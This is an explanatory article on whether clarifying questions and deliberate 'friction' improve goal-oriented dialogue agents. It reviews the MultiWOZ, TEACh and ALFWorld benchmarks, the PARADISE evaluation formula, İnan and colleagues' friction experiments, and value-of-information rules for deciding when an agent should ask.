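# Whether and when clarifying questions and deliberate pauses improve goal-oriented dialogue agents

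## Goal-oriented dialogue and the case for slowing it down

A goal-oriented dialogue agent is a computer system that converses with a person to complete a specific task, such as booking a hotel, fetching an object or repairing code. Early agents gave out train and bus times over the telephone. Most new ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Users rarely tell an agent everything it needs. For example, a request for "a hotel in Cambridge for three people" doesn't specify an area or a price. Researchers call such requests underspecified. The agent can book a hotel based on its best guess, or it can briefly delay the exchange by asking which area the user would like, saying which area it is assuming, or pausing before it acts.

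For decades, designers mostly treated the delays from clarifying questions and pauses as a drawback to minimize. Some researchers now argue that a well-placed delay improves the result. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether agents that ask questions get more bookings right, and partly about what should count as a good result.

### How an agent keeps track of a request

*End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic design as a chain of components. The first turns the user's sentence into a structured record of the user's intent (find a hotel) and the details given (three people). A state tracker merges this record with earlier turns and queries a database. A policy then chooses the next action, such as requesting a missing detail or offering a hotel, and a last component puts the action into words. A single language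 model can now perform all these steps, but it still has to choose whether to ask a question or make a booking next.

The tracker keeps a running record called the dialogue state, a set of slots for the attributes that matter to the task, each with a value or a blank. For the Cambridge request, the state holds *people = 3*, with *area* and *price range* blank. (This example assumes the user has already given the dates, which any agent would need to book.) If the agent listens to speech and may mishear, the state holds probabilities instead, such as 0.8 that the user said three and 0.2 that they said two. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) defines the state this way. When *area* is blank, the user may not care about the area, in which case a question only wastes their time, or they may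 take it for granted that the hotel will be central, and the state is the same in both cases.

Researchers test a tracker by comparing its record with the correct one after each user turn. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot is right, so a tracker that gets the number of guests and the price range right but the area wrong scores nothing for that turn. In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) tested a tracker on restaurant dialogues and reported 89.7 per cent overall slot accuracy but 80.9 per cent joint goal accuracy.

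An agent can keep a correct record of the dialogue and still fail the task. Task success is the share of dialogues or tasks in which the end state meets all the requirements. For a hotel, the agent has to find one that fits and supply every detail the user asked for, such as the postcode. When Budzianowski and colleagues gave a model the correct dialogue state at every turn, it still offered a suitable venue in only 71 per cent of cases and answered all the user's requests in 61 per cent. Task success also covers only the requirements written into the test. If the test's goal does not mention an area, a hotel on the edge of town passes, even if a real traveller would have disliked it. Goal alignment, a broader notion, is how well the agent's actions match what the user wanted, including what they left unsaid.

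In linguistics, common ground means the beliefs that the parties to a conversation share and know they share. Suppose a user wants a central hotel and the agent correctly guesses this without saying so. They now share a belief, but the user doesn't know that, and would have had no chance to object if the guess had been wrong. One question and its answer would make the preference common ground.

Much of the research on these agents uses simulated users instead of people. An agent that learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, needs more conversations than anyone could hold with real users. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built a program that plays the user. It draws a goal, such as two tickets for a certain film at nine tomorrow evening, hides it from the agent, and works through a stack of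 things still to say. The dialogue succeeds only if the agent answers all the simulated user's questions and books the right tickets within a turn limit. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) describes a similar simulator for hotels and trains, which speaks from a list of unfinished goals and stops when the list is empty. Today the user simulator is typically a language model with a goal in its instructions. Simulators remain central to this research. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for example, describes training an agent to ask questions against a simulator with full access to the user's hidden intent. Li, Lipton and colleagues knew of no accepted way to measure how closely such a program resembles a person.

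### Three test beds

MultiWOZ is the standard collection of booking conversations, with 10,438 written dialogues across seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. Budzianowski and colleagues had crowd workers play a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The clerk stood in for the dialogue system and searched a database through a web form. In one sample goal, the tourist wants a four-star hotel in the centre of Cambridge with free wifi, for three people and five nights.

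*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) paired people to complete household tasks through conversation in a simulated home. The Commander knows the task and can look up where things are, but only the Follower can move and handle objects. In an exchange that *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) reproduces, the Commander asks for coffee in a clean mug, the Follower asks how many, and the Commander answers one. The dataset contains 3,047 sessions. Software checks whether a task succeeded by the state of the objects, so making coffee succeeds if there is a clean mug full of coffee at the end.

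*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household tasks from an earlier visual benchmark into a text game with no conversation. The agent receives its goal once, then types commands and reads short descriptions of what happened. A typical goal is to put a pillow in an armchair (*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, 2026).

Both household test beds are still in use. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) reports results on TEACh, and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results on ALFWorld. In TEACh, one person has the knowledge and the other does the work, so they have to talk. In ALFWorld, the goal is already complete, and the agent mostly lacks the locations of objects, which it can find by opening drawers. Adding a helpful user to ALFWorld therefore gives the agent a shortcut through the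 search. In the Cambridge case, the agent can't find the missing fact by searching because only the user knows it.

### Why designers made agents quick

A comparison from 1995 of two agents that gave out Italian train times shows the trade-off. One agent checked details outright ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?"). The other slipped its check into the next question. The first completed more transactions, but its dialogues ran about twice as long, and the researchers could not say which of these mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, took this as their starting point and proposed a single score for a dialogue:

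Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

κ (kappa) measures task success as how often the details that agent and user exchanged match the ones the task called for, corrected for chance. It is calculated as κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the observed share of matches and P(E) is the share expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the time taken, or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N rescales every quantity by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (its typical spread), because κ, time and utterance counts have no common unit. The weights α and wᵢ give the importance of success and of each cost. Walker and colleagues obtain them by asking users how satisfied they were and fitting the formula to the ratings by linear regression.

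This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of an extra question. Suppose α is 0.5 and the only cost is the number of turns, with a weight of 0.3. Across all dialogues, κ averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and length averages 6 turns with a standard deviation of 2. The agent can book the Cambridge hotel in 5 turns, or ask about the area first and take 6.

| What the agent does | Turns | κ | Score |
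| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books at once, and the area suits the user | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.65 |
| Books at once, and the area is wrong | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.35 |
| Asks about the area, then books | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.50 |

Asking a question lowers the score by 0.15 if the guess would have been right and raises it by 0.85 if the guess would have been wrong. Asking therefore raises the average score when the chance of a wrong guess is above 15 per cent.

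So PARADISE has no built-in penalty for questions, and users' ratings determine how much a turn counts against an agent. In Walker and colleagues' example, which uses made-up data for sixteen users, the formula keeps the number of repair utterances but drops the total number of utterances, because the two are so closely correlated that the regression needs only one. Repair utterances have a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.40 for success. The careful agent scores −0.44 and the quick one 0.44, though the difference is not statistically significant. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of success cannot distinguish better correct solutions from worse ones, and that the better ones might come from the more heavily penalized dialogues. This weakness matters for the Cambridge request. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, notes that PARADISE was long a baseline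 but that researchers now use it much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

Researchers who trained agents by reinforcement learning usually set the penalty for each turn by hand. In the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, a dialogue earns 20 points if it succeeds and loses one point for every turn. A question that takes one turn is then worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, a modest threshold. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) also subtracts a small amount per turn to discourage long dialogues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) explicitly states the premise that "shorter dialogue is better".

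A flat penalty is crude, though. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) includes a simulated conversation in which the agent asks for the travel time, gets an answer, and asks again. The user objects, "You already knew that!" The agent loses one point for the pointless repetition, the same as for the useful question before it. The dialogue still earns 17 points in total and counts as a success, even though the search found nothing.

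Language models have also acquired a preference for speed, though from a different source. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases. Larger models were not clearly better. They partly attribute this to training that rewards direct answers to single messages, which in effect penalises a model for asking. They instead trained a model with a reward that measures how completely the final answer covers what the user needed, minus a constant penalty for each turn. This model draws out missing information on over 88 per cent of vague queries without pestering users whose queries are complete. A penalty per turn therefore seems to do little harm as long as the rest of the reward measures what the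 user really wanted.

### The argument for friction

In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should stop treating length as a defect. They object that the usual policies and evaluation methods favour short conversations, for example by penalising each additional turn. They propose adding what they call positive friction, "intentional movements that slow down the course of an interaction" for a good long-term effect. A slowing move is any single utterance or act of this kind, and they distinguish five kinds, including questions and stated assumptions. They acknowledge that a slowing move may not be strictly necessary for the task and that the user may find it intrusive, but say it can prompt both sides to reflect on assumptions they are unsure of. Because slowing moves are defined by their intended effect, they can fail, and İnan and colleagues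 warn that too much probing without any action will frustrate people.

Their case rests on two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that a question about the area adds to the common ground and tells the agent what the user wants, so the booking is more likely to be right. Researchers in the older tradition can accept this, because a reward that counts successes already reflects it. The second is that a moment to think may lead the user to reconsider their own goal or notice that the agent has assumed something. Task success does not measure this benefit, and satisfaction ratings taken at the end of the conversation may even count against it if the user disliked the interruption and the benefit comes later. This objection therefore applies to PARADISE too, even though its weights are not fixed in advance.

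The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, supported the work through its Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) programme, which focuses mainly on risks to the user. DARPA's *FACT* page argues that companies have a commercial incentive to make AI pleasant to use, and that this "frictionless" experience may lead people to use its output uncritically and overlook unintended consequences. DARPA asked for algorithms that infer both sides' assumptions from the dialogue so far, assess the consequences of a proposed action, and show the user hidden drawbacks before they decide. Its sample interventions include "Have you explored other options?" and a request to check the machine's own assumptions. DARPA intends the programme for high-stakes decisions, and booking a hotel is a lower-stakes substitute for these.

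Malihe Alikhani, who co-wrote *Better Slow than Sorry*, gives a similar reason in Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*: people assume that instant, human-sounding answers are correct. Alikhani would rather have a model that can tell a patient that it doesn't know and that they should call their nurse.

Some evidence supports this worry. A second FACT team, from the universities of Southern California, Maryland and Sydney, has worked mostly on the negotiation game Diplomacy, but its Maryland project page also lists a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. People who read a language model's explanations checked claims much faster than people who used a search engine, with similar accuracy overall. When the model was wrong, they trusted it too much and did worse than the baseline. Showing them arguments for and against each claim, a way of making them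 stop and weigh it, reduced this overreliance but worked no better than simply showing them the retrieved evidence.

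## Five kinds of slowing move and their test on booking and household tasks

İnan and colleagues sort slowing moves into five kinds. They looked for all five in conversations between people, then instructed language-model agents to use three of them on booking and household tasks. Below is an invented example of each kind, set in the Cambridge hotel booking.

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
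| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption reveal | States a belief they are acting on | "I'm assuming you want to be in the centre." |
| Reflective pause | Hesitates before going on | "Hmm, let me think about that." |
| Reinforcement | Repeats a point to give it more weight | "Again, you can't cancel this booking." |
| Overspecification | Gives more detail than the listener strictly needs | "That's a hotel in the centre, for three people, as you asked." |
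| Probing | Asks about the user's wishes or the situation | "Which area would you like?" |

The wording of an utterance doesn't determine which kind it is. "I think the mug is clean?" ends in a question mark, but İnan and colleagues count it as an assumption reveal because the speaker is stating a belief. "Want to try another option?" is a real question, but they don't count it as friction because its purpose is to move the conversation along. The kinds also overlap. When an agent confirms a booking by listing everything the user asked for, they call it overspecification. But the agent is also repeating something, as in reinforcement, and giving the user a chance to catch a mistake, which is the main use of an assumption reveal.

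Whether an utterance slows the task depends on what it interrupts. Their household agent can't speak and act in the same step, so anything it says delays the work. A booking agent mostly talks anyway, so an utterance slows the task only if the agent could have moved on without it. İnan and colleagues notice that nearly every question might then be friction, because a speaker could always guess instead of asking. They reject that conclusion because of examples like "Want to try another option?", but their definition still covers the most ordinary question in the field, such as which area the user wants. Booking agents asked that long before anyone called it friction. Much of what the experiments test as probing is the old task of filling blank slots.

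### How far people agree on the labels

İnan and colleagues had ten students annotate 494 utterances, and dropped one student from the analysis. The students labelled the friction in existing utterances in a detection task and supplied their own friction in a production task. They chose among the five kinds and their subcategories.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected statistic that PARADISE uses for task success, measured agreement between annotators. The two who agreed most reached about 0.42 on the five kinds, and other pairs did worse. If two people would agree on 30 per cent of utterances by chance, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that this pair agreed on 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.70, or about 59 per cent, and gave different labels to about two utterances in five.

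İnan and colleagues then tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as an annotator. It reached a kappa of 0.50 against the students' majority vote, which isn't comparable to the 0.42 among the students themselves. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so most annotators would match it better than they match each other.

In a fairer comparison, they took the majority vote of five students and checked how well it matched the labels of the other four. On average, GPT-4o agreed with those four more than the majority vote did. They suggest that the task is subjective and that a small panel's majority may reflect its members' tastes. They used GPT-4o, which was also the cheapest option, for all their remaining labelling.

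A kappa of 0.50 is compatible with either random or systematic labelling errors, and how far the labels can be trusted depends on which they contain. Random errors make the five kinds of move look more alike, so a difference that still shows up is probably real, and counts over hundreds of utterances can be informative even if many of the individual labels are wrong. Systematic errors are worse because more data won't fix them. If GPT-4o tends to label anything with a question mark as probing, for example, a finding that requests are mostly probing comes partly from the labeller.

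There is some reason to suspect systematic errors in GPT-4o's labels. Sarkar, Srikanth and Pellegrin (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied chat logs in which people get help with the Ubuntu operating system. They use "friction" differently, to mean disruptions that arise when the common ground breaks down, and found that these correlate with whether the task succeeds. Language models recognised the overt cases but struggled with subtler ones that depended on context or technical knowledge. Labelling deliberate slowing moves is a different task, but some of these moves also depend on context. A question can usually be recognised from its wording, whereas spotting reinforcement or overspecification requires knowing what the speakers have already said and what they both know. GPT-4o's labels for probing are therefore probably more trustworthy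 than its labels for the other kinds.

### Where people slow down

İnan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 50 utterances for each dialogue act in two collections of conversations, MultiWOZ and TEACh. A dialogue act is what an utterance does, such as requesting a detail or confirming a booking. They did the same for each persuasion strategy in a third collection, PersuasionForGood, where one person tries to persuade another to give to charity.

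Almost every dialogue act occurred both with and without friction. When something goes wrong in TEACh, a speaker may just report the failure, reveal an assumption by suggesting an alternative, or describe the failure in more detail than necessary. So the dialogue act alone isn't enough to tell whether the speaker is slowing things down. Requests are the main exception. GPT-4o labelled nearly all of them as probing, and İnan and colleagues describe them as "inherently frictive" because they seek information about the user's preferences or the surroundings. The taxonomy therefore adds little to the labels researchers already had for requests.

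Probing and overspecification were the most common kinds overall. Pauses were more common in TEACh, where the speakers are also handling objects, and several of the persuasion strategies relied on assumption reveals and reinforcement. These counts don't measure how common friction is in everyday conversation, because the sample has 50 utterances from every act, which gives rare acts as much weight as frequent ones.

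To see when people slow down, İnan and colleagues labelled one random turn from each of 1,000 randomly chosen MultiWOZ dialogues. For each kind of friction, they calculated how far into the dialogue it occurred on average, and how long the dialogues containing it were. Probing tended to come early, and assumption reveals and pauses tended to appear in longer dialogues. The differences in position were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Most researchers wouldn't call the differences in length significant, since differences at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if friction had nothing to do with length (p = 0.1).

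İnan and colleagues conclude that people use friction strategically and that it often slows conversations down. The data fit this reading but don't establish it. Drawing turns at random keeps the data points independent but doesn't randomize the friction. A traveller with a complicated request will probably hear more assumptions and also need more turns, even if the assumptions don't slow anything down. The early probing also has a plain explanation, since a clerk who hasn't been told the area has to ask for it before searching.

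A turn's position also depends on the length of its dialogue. A random turn is on average about the tenth in a dialogue of twenty turns and about the fifth in a dialogue of ten. Any kind of friction that is more common in long dialogues will therefore also seem to come late.

### The agents and their simulated users

An experiment can get closer to cause and effect by changing what the agent does and keeping the task the same. Both of the agents that İnan and colleagues tested build on ReAct, a method for getting a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes down a short piece of reasoning, takes an action, reads what happened, and repeats. Formally, a policy π chooses each action from everything the agent has seen and done so far:

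aₜ = π(cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, such as finding that a drawer is empty, and aₜ is the action that follows, such as opening the next drawer.

For bookings they used AutoTOD, in which a single language model replaces the classic chain of components. The model gets a description of the task and access to outside services, such as databases. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Current models are much more capable, so the differences between conditions are more interesting than the absolute scores.

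The household tasks came from ALFWorld, where the original agent has nobody to talk to. İnan and colleagues therefore followed ReSpAct, which one of them, Vardhan Dongre, had developed with others. ReSpAct extends ReAct by adding speaking to the agent's possible actions. An agent that needs a knife can open a drawer or ask, "Where should I search for the knife in the kitchen?" The user's reply becomes part of the context for the agent's next choice. Speaking uses up a step, just as opening a drawer does.

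GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both settings. For MultiWOZ, the goal and the user's opening line came from the dataset, and the conversation ended when the simulated user judged that its goal had been met. A simulated user like this can tell the agent more about the goal when asked, but it has no reason to reconsider the goal, which is fixed in its instructions. The experiment can therefore test whether friction helps the agent understand the request, but not whether it makes people reconsider what they want.

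İnan and colleagues introduced friction by adding a definition and an example of each kind of slowing move to the agent's prompt. The agent then decided when to use it. One condition combined assumption reveals, overspecification and probing in a single prompt. The researchers picked these three because they occur most often in the datasets.

They left out reinforcement and reflective pauses, although their abstract lists pausing among the moves they expect to help. Evidence on whether pausing raises task success therefore has to come from other studies. This set-up would have suited pauses badly anyway, because a language model played the user, and a delay gives a model nothing new to work with, whereas a person could use the time to think.

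The two tests also scored success differently. The MultiWOZ test used 100 randomly chosen test dialogues. GPT-4o-mini, which also played the agent and the user, read each finished dialogue and answered questions about whether the agent had met all the user's goals. The ALFWorld test used 134 games held out for evaluation, and a game counted as a success if the objects ended up in the right places and states.

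### What happened to task success

The table shows averages over three runs. The figures after the ± signs show the spread around each average.

| Slowing moves in the prompt | MultiWOZ success (%) | MultiWOZ turns | ALFWorld success (%) | ALFWorld speaking turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 4.8 | 51.5 ± 0.8 | 0 |
| Assumption reveal | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 4.5 | 52.2 ± 0.9 | 6.1 |
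| Probing | 59.9 ± 0.8 | 4.6 | 59.0 ± 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Overspecification | 61.9 ± 0.8 | 4.7 | 52.9 ± 2.8 | 9.8 |
| All three | 62.8 ± 1.3 | 4.8 | 46.1 ± 1.3 | 13.2 |

These figures come from the preprint, which İnan and colleagues first posted in January 2025. They presented the work that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Both versions have the same abstract, which gives no figures.

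On bookings, the average rose with every kind of slowing move and was highest with all three together. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, probing helped considerably, the other two kinds made almost no difference, and the agent with all three did worse than the agent that couldn't speak. İnan and colleagues conclude that friction improves task success in both settings. For the household tasks, that is true of probing but hard to defend as a general claim.

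Some of these differences are small relative to the spread across runs. In ALFWorld, assumption reveals gained 0.7 points and overspecification 1.4, both less than the spread of their own scores. In MultiWOZ, the 2.6-point gain from assumption reveals barely exceeds the baseline's spread of 2.3. Four differences are at least twice the larger of the two spreads involved: in ALFWorld, the gain from probing (7.5 points) and the loss from all three moves (5.4), and in MultiWOZ, the gains from overspecification (5.5) and from all three moves (6.4).

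The spread over runs also leaves out chance variation from the choice of test dialogues. With 100 dialogues and a success rate near 60 per cent, the standard error of a single score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The best MultiWOZ gain is about six dialogues in a hundred, so a different set of 100 could easily have produced a noticeably different gain.

Comparing the agents task by task would give a more precise answer, because a hard task tends to be hard for every agent. In ALFWorld, probing raised the average from 69 successful games to 79. If ten games went from failure to success and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 500. If twenty games improved and ten got worse, the net gain would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. İnan and colleagues report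 totals and averages, which fit either case.

### Why restating the request might help with bookings

The booking agents became more successful without taking more turns on average. İnan and colleagues write on their project page that conversations with several slowing moves are "longer but ultimately more successful", but in the MultiWOZ simulation the average was 4.8 turns both with no slowing moves and with all three kinds, and slightly lower with any single kind. Individual turns may have become wordier, but these averages don't show the trade-off that worried earlier designers, in which each question adds a turn.

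As a result, even a reward that penalises length would favour the slower agent. Under the reward from the reinforcement-learning benchmark described earlier, which gives 20 points for success and subtracts one point per turn, the agent without friction would average 0.564 × 20 − 4.8, or about 6.5 points, and the agent with all three kinds would average about 7.8. This result counts against the argument that traditional measures are biased against friction.

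The agent with all three kinds of friction in its prompt almost never used assumption reveals. About 56 per cent of its turns contained friction, made up of 33 per cent probing and 23 per cent overspecification. The best booking result therefore comes from mixing questions with restated details.

Overspecification did best of the kinds used alone. The agent typically did this when confirming a booking, by listing all the requirements the user had given. İnan and colleagues think this helps the user steer the rest of the conversation. For example, a simulated user who hears "a hotel in the centre, for three people" can notice that the agent has forgotten the free parking. This is plausible, and it would be a benefit if real people reacted the same way.

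At least two other mechanisms could produce the same gain, though. First, writing out all the requirements may make the agent less likely to overlook one, because a language model produces each sentence based on the text so far. If so, the agent could get the same improvement by writing the list in its private reasoning, without troubling the user. Second, the judge works from the dialogue, and a dialogue that spells out every requirement makes it easier to find evidence that the agent met them. Some of the gain might then come from clearer evidence rather than better bookings. Checking the bookings directly against a database would show how much.

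The prompts also complicate the comparison, because the agents with friction received extra definitions and examples that the baseline agent did not. Extra guidance about how to handle a booking could help a small model even if none of it concerned friction. A good control would be a prompt of similar length with advice on some other aspect of the task.

It's also unclear how much friction the baseline had. İnan and colleagues list it as having none, but a booking agent that never asks for a missing detail would be very unusual, and they count nearly all such requests in the corpora as probing. They probably mean that the prompt didn't call for friction. If so, the experiment compares an agent that asks some questions with one told to ask more, or better ones, and the 3.5-point gain from probing understates the value of asking questions at all.

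The simulated user may also limit that gain. It has its goal from the start and can bring up the remaining requirements without being asked. Real users sometimes do this too, but they also leave things out because they haven't thought of them or take them for granted.

### Why questions help with household tasks, and too much talk doesn't

In ALFWorld, probing cut the agent's average number of physical actions from 19.9 without dialogue to 6.1. Successful runs with probing contained only 2.2 speaking turns on average. If the 6.1 figure also describes successful runs, the probing agent needed about eight steps in total, not counting its reasoning, compared with about twenty for the silent agent.

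The likely reason is that an agent that is told where the knife is doesn't have to search the drawers. The question saves it time without resolving any doubt about what the user wants.

This makes the comparison with the baseline hard to interpret. The silent agent had no user, whereas the probing agent could both ask questions and draw on a second party's knowledge or guesses about the house. Agents using the other two kinds of friction, stating assumptions and overspecifying, also talked to a simulated user for about as many turns, but they hardly improved. So having a user to talk to wasn't enough, and it mattered that the agent asked questions. But the answers might still account for the entire gain. Researchers could test this by giving the silent agent the same hints at the start of each game, or by having the probing agent question a user who doesn't know where anything is.

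İnan and colleagues conjecture that the agent with all three kinds did worse than the silent one because it ran out of steps. The environment stops a game after a fixed number of steps, and every remark uses one up. They report that friction took up 12.2 per cent of the steps with assumption reveals, 17.0 with probing, 19.6 with overspecification and 26.4 with all three. Each percentage is the number of speaking turns divided by 50, which implies a limit of 50 steps per game. The agent with all three kinds used 13.2 of them for talking and had about 37 left for thinking and acting.

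The step limit surely caused some of the failures, but it seems unlikely to explain them all. Overspecification alone took 9.8 speaking turns and did no measurable harm. With 13.2 turns, success was nearly seven percentage points lower, a large drop for three or four more steps out of fifty. The silent agent averaged 19.9 physical actions, so the 37 steps left after speaking should often have been enough.

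The mix of remarks may matter as much as their number. Only probing clearly helped in ALFWorld, and an agent prompted with three kinds of friction may use turns for assumptions and restatements instead of questions. The goal in ALFWorld is a single complete sentence, so repeating it back to the user helps very little, whereas a booking has many requirements that an agent can lose track of. The longer prompt may also have distracted the model from the task. Running the same agents with a limit of 100 steps would be a simple way to separate these explanations, because the agent with all three kinds should catch up if the step limit caused the gap.

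Another possibility is that the probing agent talked so much that it ran out of steps. It averaged 8.5 speaking turns per game, but only 2.2 in the games it completed. If the first average covers all the games, the failed ones averaged about 17 or 18. But an agent may also keep asking questions because it is already stuck, for example because it can't find an object or has misunderstood an answer. In that case, a cap on the number of questions would save steps but wouldn't prevent many failures.

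İnan and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of friction to each user, since people differ in how they weigh speed against a better result. The ALFWorld results point to a more basic requirement, that the agent be able to tell whether another question is likely to help it make progress.

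## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that can't tell whether a question will help can only follow a fixed rule, such as asking whenever a slot is blank. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a better rule, which is to ask if the answer would, on average, improve the agent's next action enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. The calculation is easy, but the agent has to estimate the inputs from a few lines of conversation, which is hard. The usual way of training language models also discourages them from asking questions.

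### The value of an answer

Suppose the agent booking the Cambridge hotel estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the centre and a 40 per cent chance that they want to be near the station. A booking in the right area is worth 10 points, and one in the wrong area is worth −5 because the user has to cancel it. (The numbers are illustrative.) If the agent books in the centre without asking, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 points, compared with 1 point for booking near the station. If it asks and the user answers, it books in the right area and gets 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 4 = 6 points, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 6 points.

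Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule in general form. Let θ stand for what the user might want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for how good action a would be if the user wanted θ. The value of acting now is the expected result of the best available action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

A question q has several possible answers y, each with a probability p(y), and each would change the agent's beliefs from b to some new b′. The value of the information is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

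VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b′) − V(b)

The agent works this out for each question it could ask, subtracts the cost c, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

| The agent's belief | Value of acting now | Value of a full answer | Value if only half of answers are usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% centre, 40% station | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% centre, 5% station | 9.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

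The last column covers users who reply "wherever you think best", which gives the agent no new information. With two options and a reliable answer, the expected gain from asking can be calculated more simply by multiplying the chance that the guess is wrong by the difference between a right and a wrong booking, here 15 points. The break-even points in the earlier PARADISE and reinforcement-learning examples come from the same calculation.

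Answers can also be wrong, for instance because the agent mishears them. Suppose it hears the area correctly nine times in ten. With a 60/40 belief, the question is still worth 4.5 points, but at 95/5 it is worth nothing because no answer would change what the agent should do. Even if it hears "near the station", the probability that the user wants the station rises only from 5 to about 32 per cent, so it should still book in the centre. An agent that followed the answer anyway would be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, and would lose 0.75 points on average by asking.

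The theory dates from the 1960s, and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* is a standard source for it. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, brought it to clarifying questions. They collected 77,097 posts from technical help forums, each with a question that another user had asked about it and the author's answer. For a new post p, their system gathers the questions and answers attached to ten similar posts and scores each question:

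EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. P is the probability of getting answer a, and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. A separate neural network estimates each. The formula leaves out the value of acting now and the burden of asking. If every question is equally burdensome, the formula can still rank questions without these terms, but it can't determine whether any of them is worth asking.

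### How language models estimate the numbers

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the missing quantities without extra training. The model first assigns a probability to each goal the user might have. It then writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts how a user with each goal would reply, which gives the probability of each answer. It then adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probability of each goal again. The designer supplies the remaining terms in the formula, U and c.

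The researchers tested the value-of-information agent on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One baseline asked a fixed number of questions. Another asked questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each task and per-question penalty. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

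A single confidence threshold treats equally confident guesses alike, even when a correct answer is worth more in one case than in another. In the mixed test, a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. If the agent is 80 per cent sure in both cases, asking a question that settles the answer raises its expected score by 0.2 points for the animal and 2 for the diagnosis. With 0.5 points deducted per question, the agent should guess the animal but ask the patient a question.

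Dong and colleagues describe their method as parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong diagnosis and for each minute of the patient's time. These values are easier to reason about than a threshold but no easier to measure. The method also looks only one question ahead. If two answers would change the booking only together, each question looks worthless and the agent asks neither.

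The results also depend on how well the model can predict its own success. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model estimated its chance of success with and without asking first, and asked when the gap exceeded a tuned threshold. Its score rose from 26.7 to 49.2 per cent on simulated travel planning but fell from 49.1 to 39.0 per cent on a game of twenty questions, perhaps because the model undervalued questions, which the game depends on.

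A simpler approach decides whether to ask based only on how unclear the request is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a single confidence score combines two sources of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure because many hotels look equally good or because the user hasn't named an area, and only the user can resolve the second. Matsnev's prompt therefore asks for two scores at every step. After some reasoning, the model rates the request from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details missing), and explains the rating. It then proposes an action and rates its confidence in that action. The agent must ask if the request's score is 0.5 or higher.

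Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and in ALFWorld, the household text game, and ran five models on 100 tasks per condition. He scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were about vague tasks with the share of vague tasks on which it asked. In ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score and 0.50 for agents that could also see their earlier scores. The corresponding shopping scores were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21.

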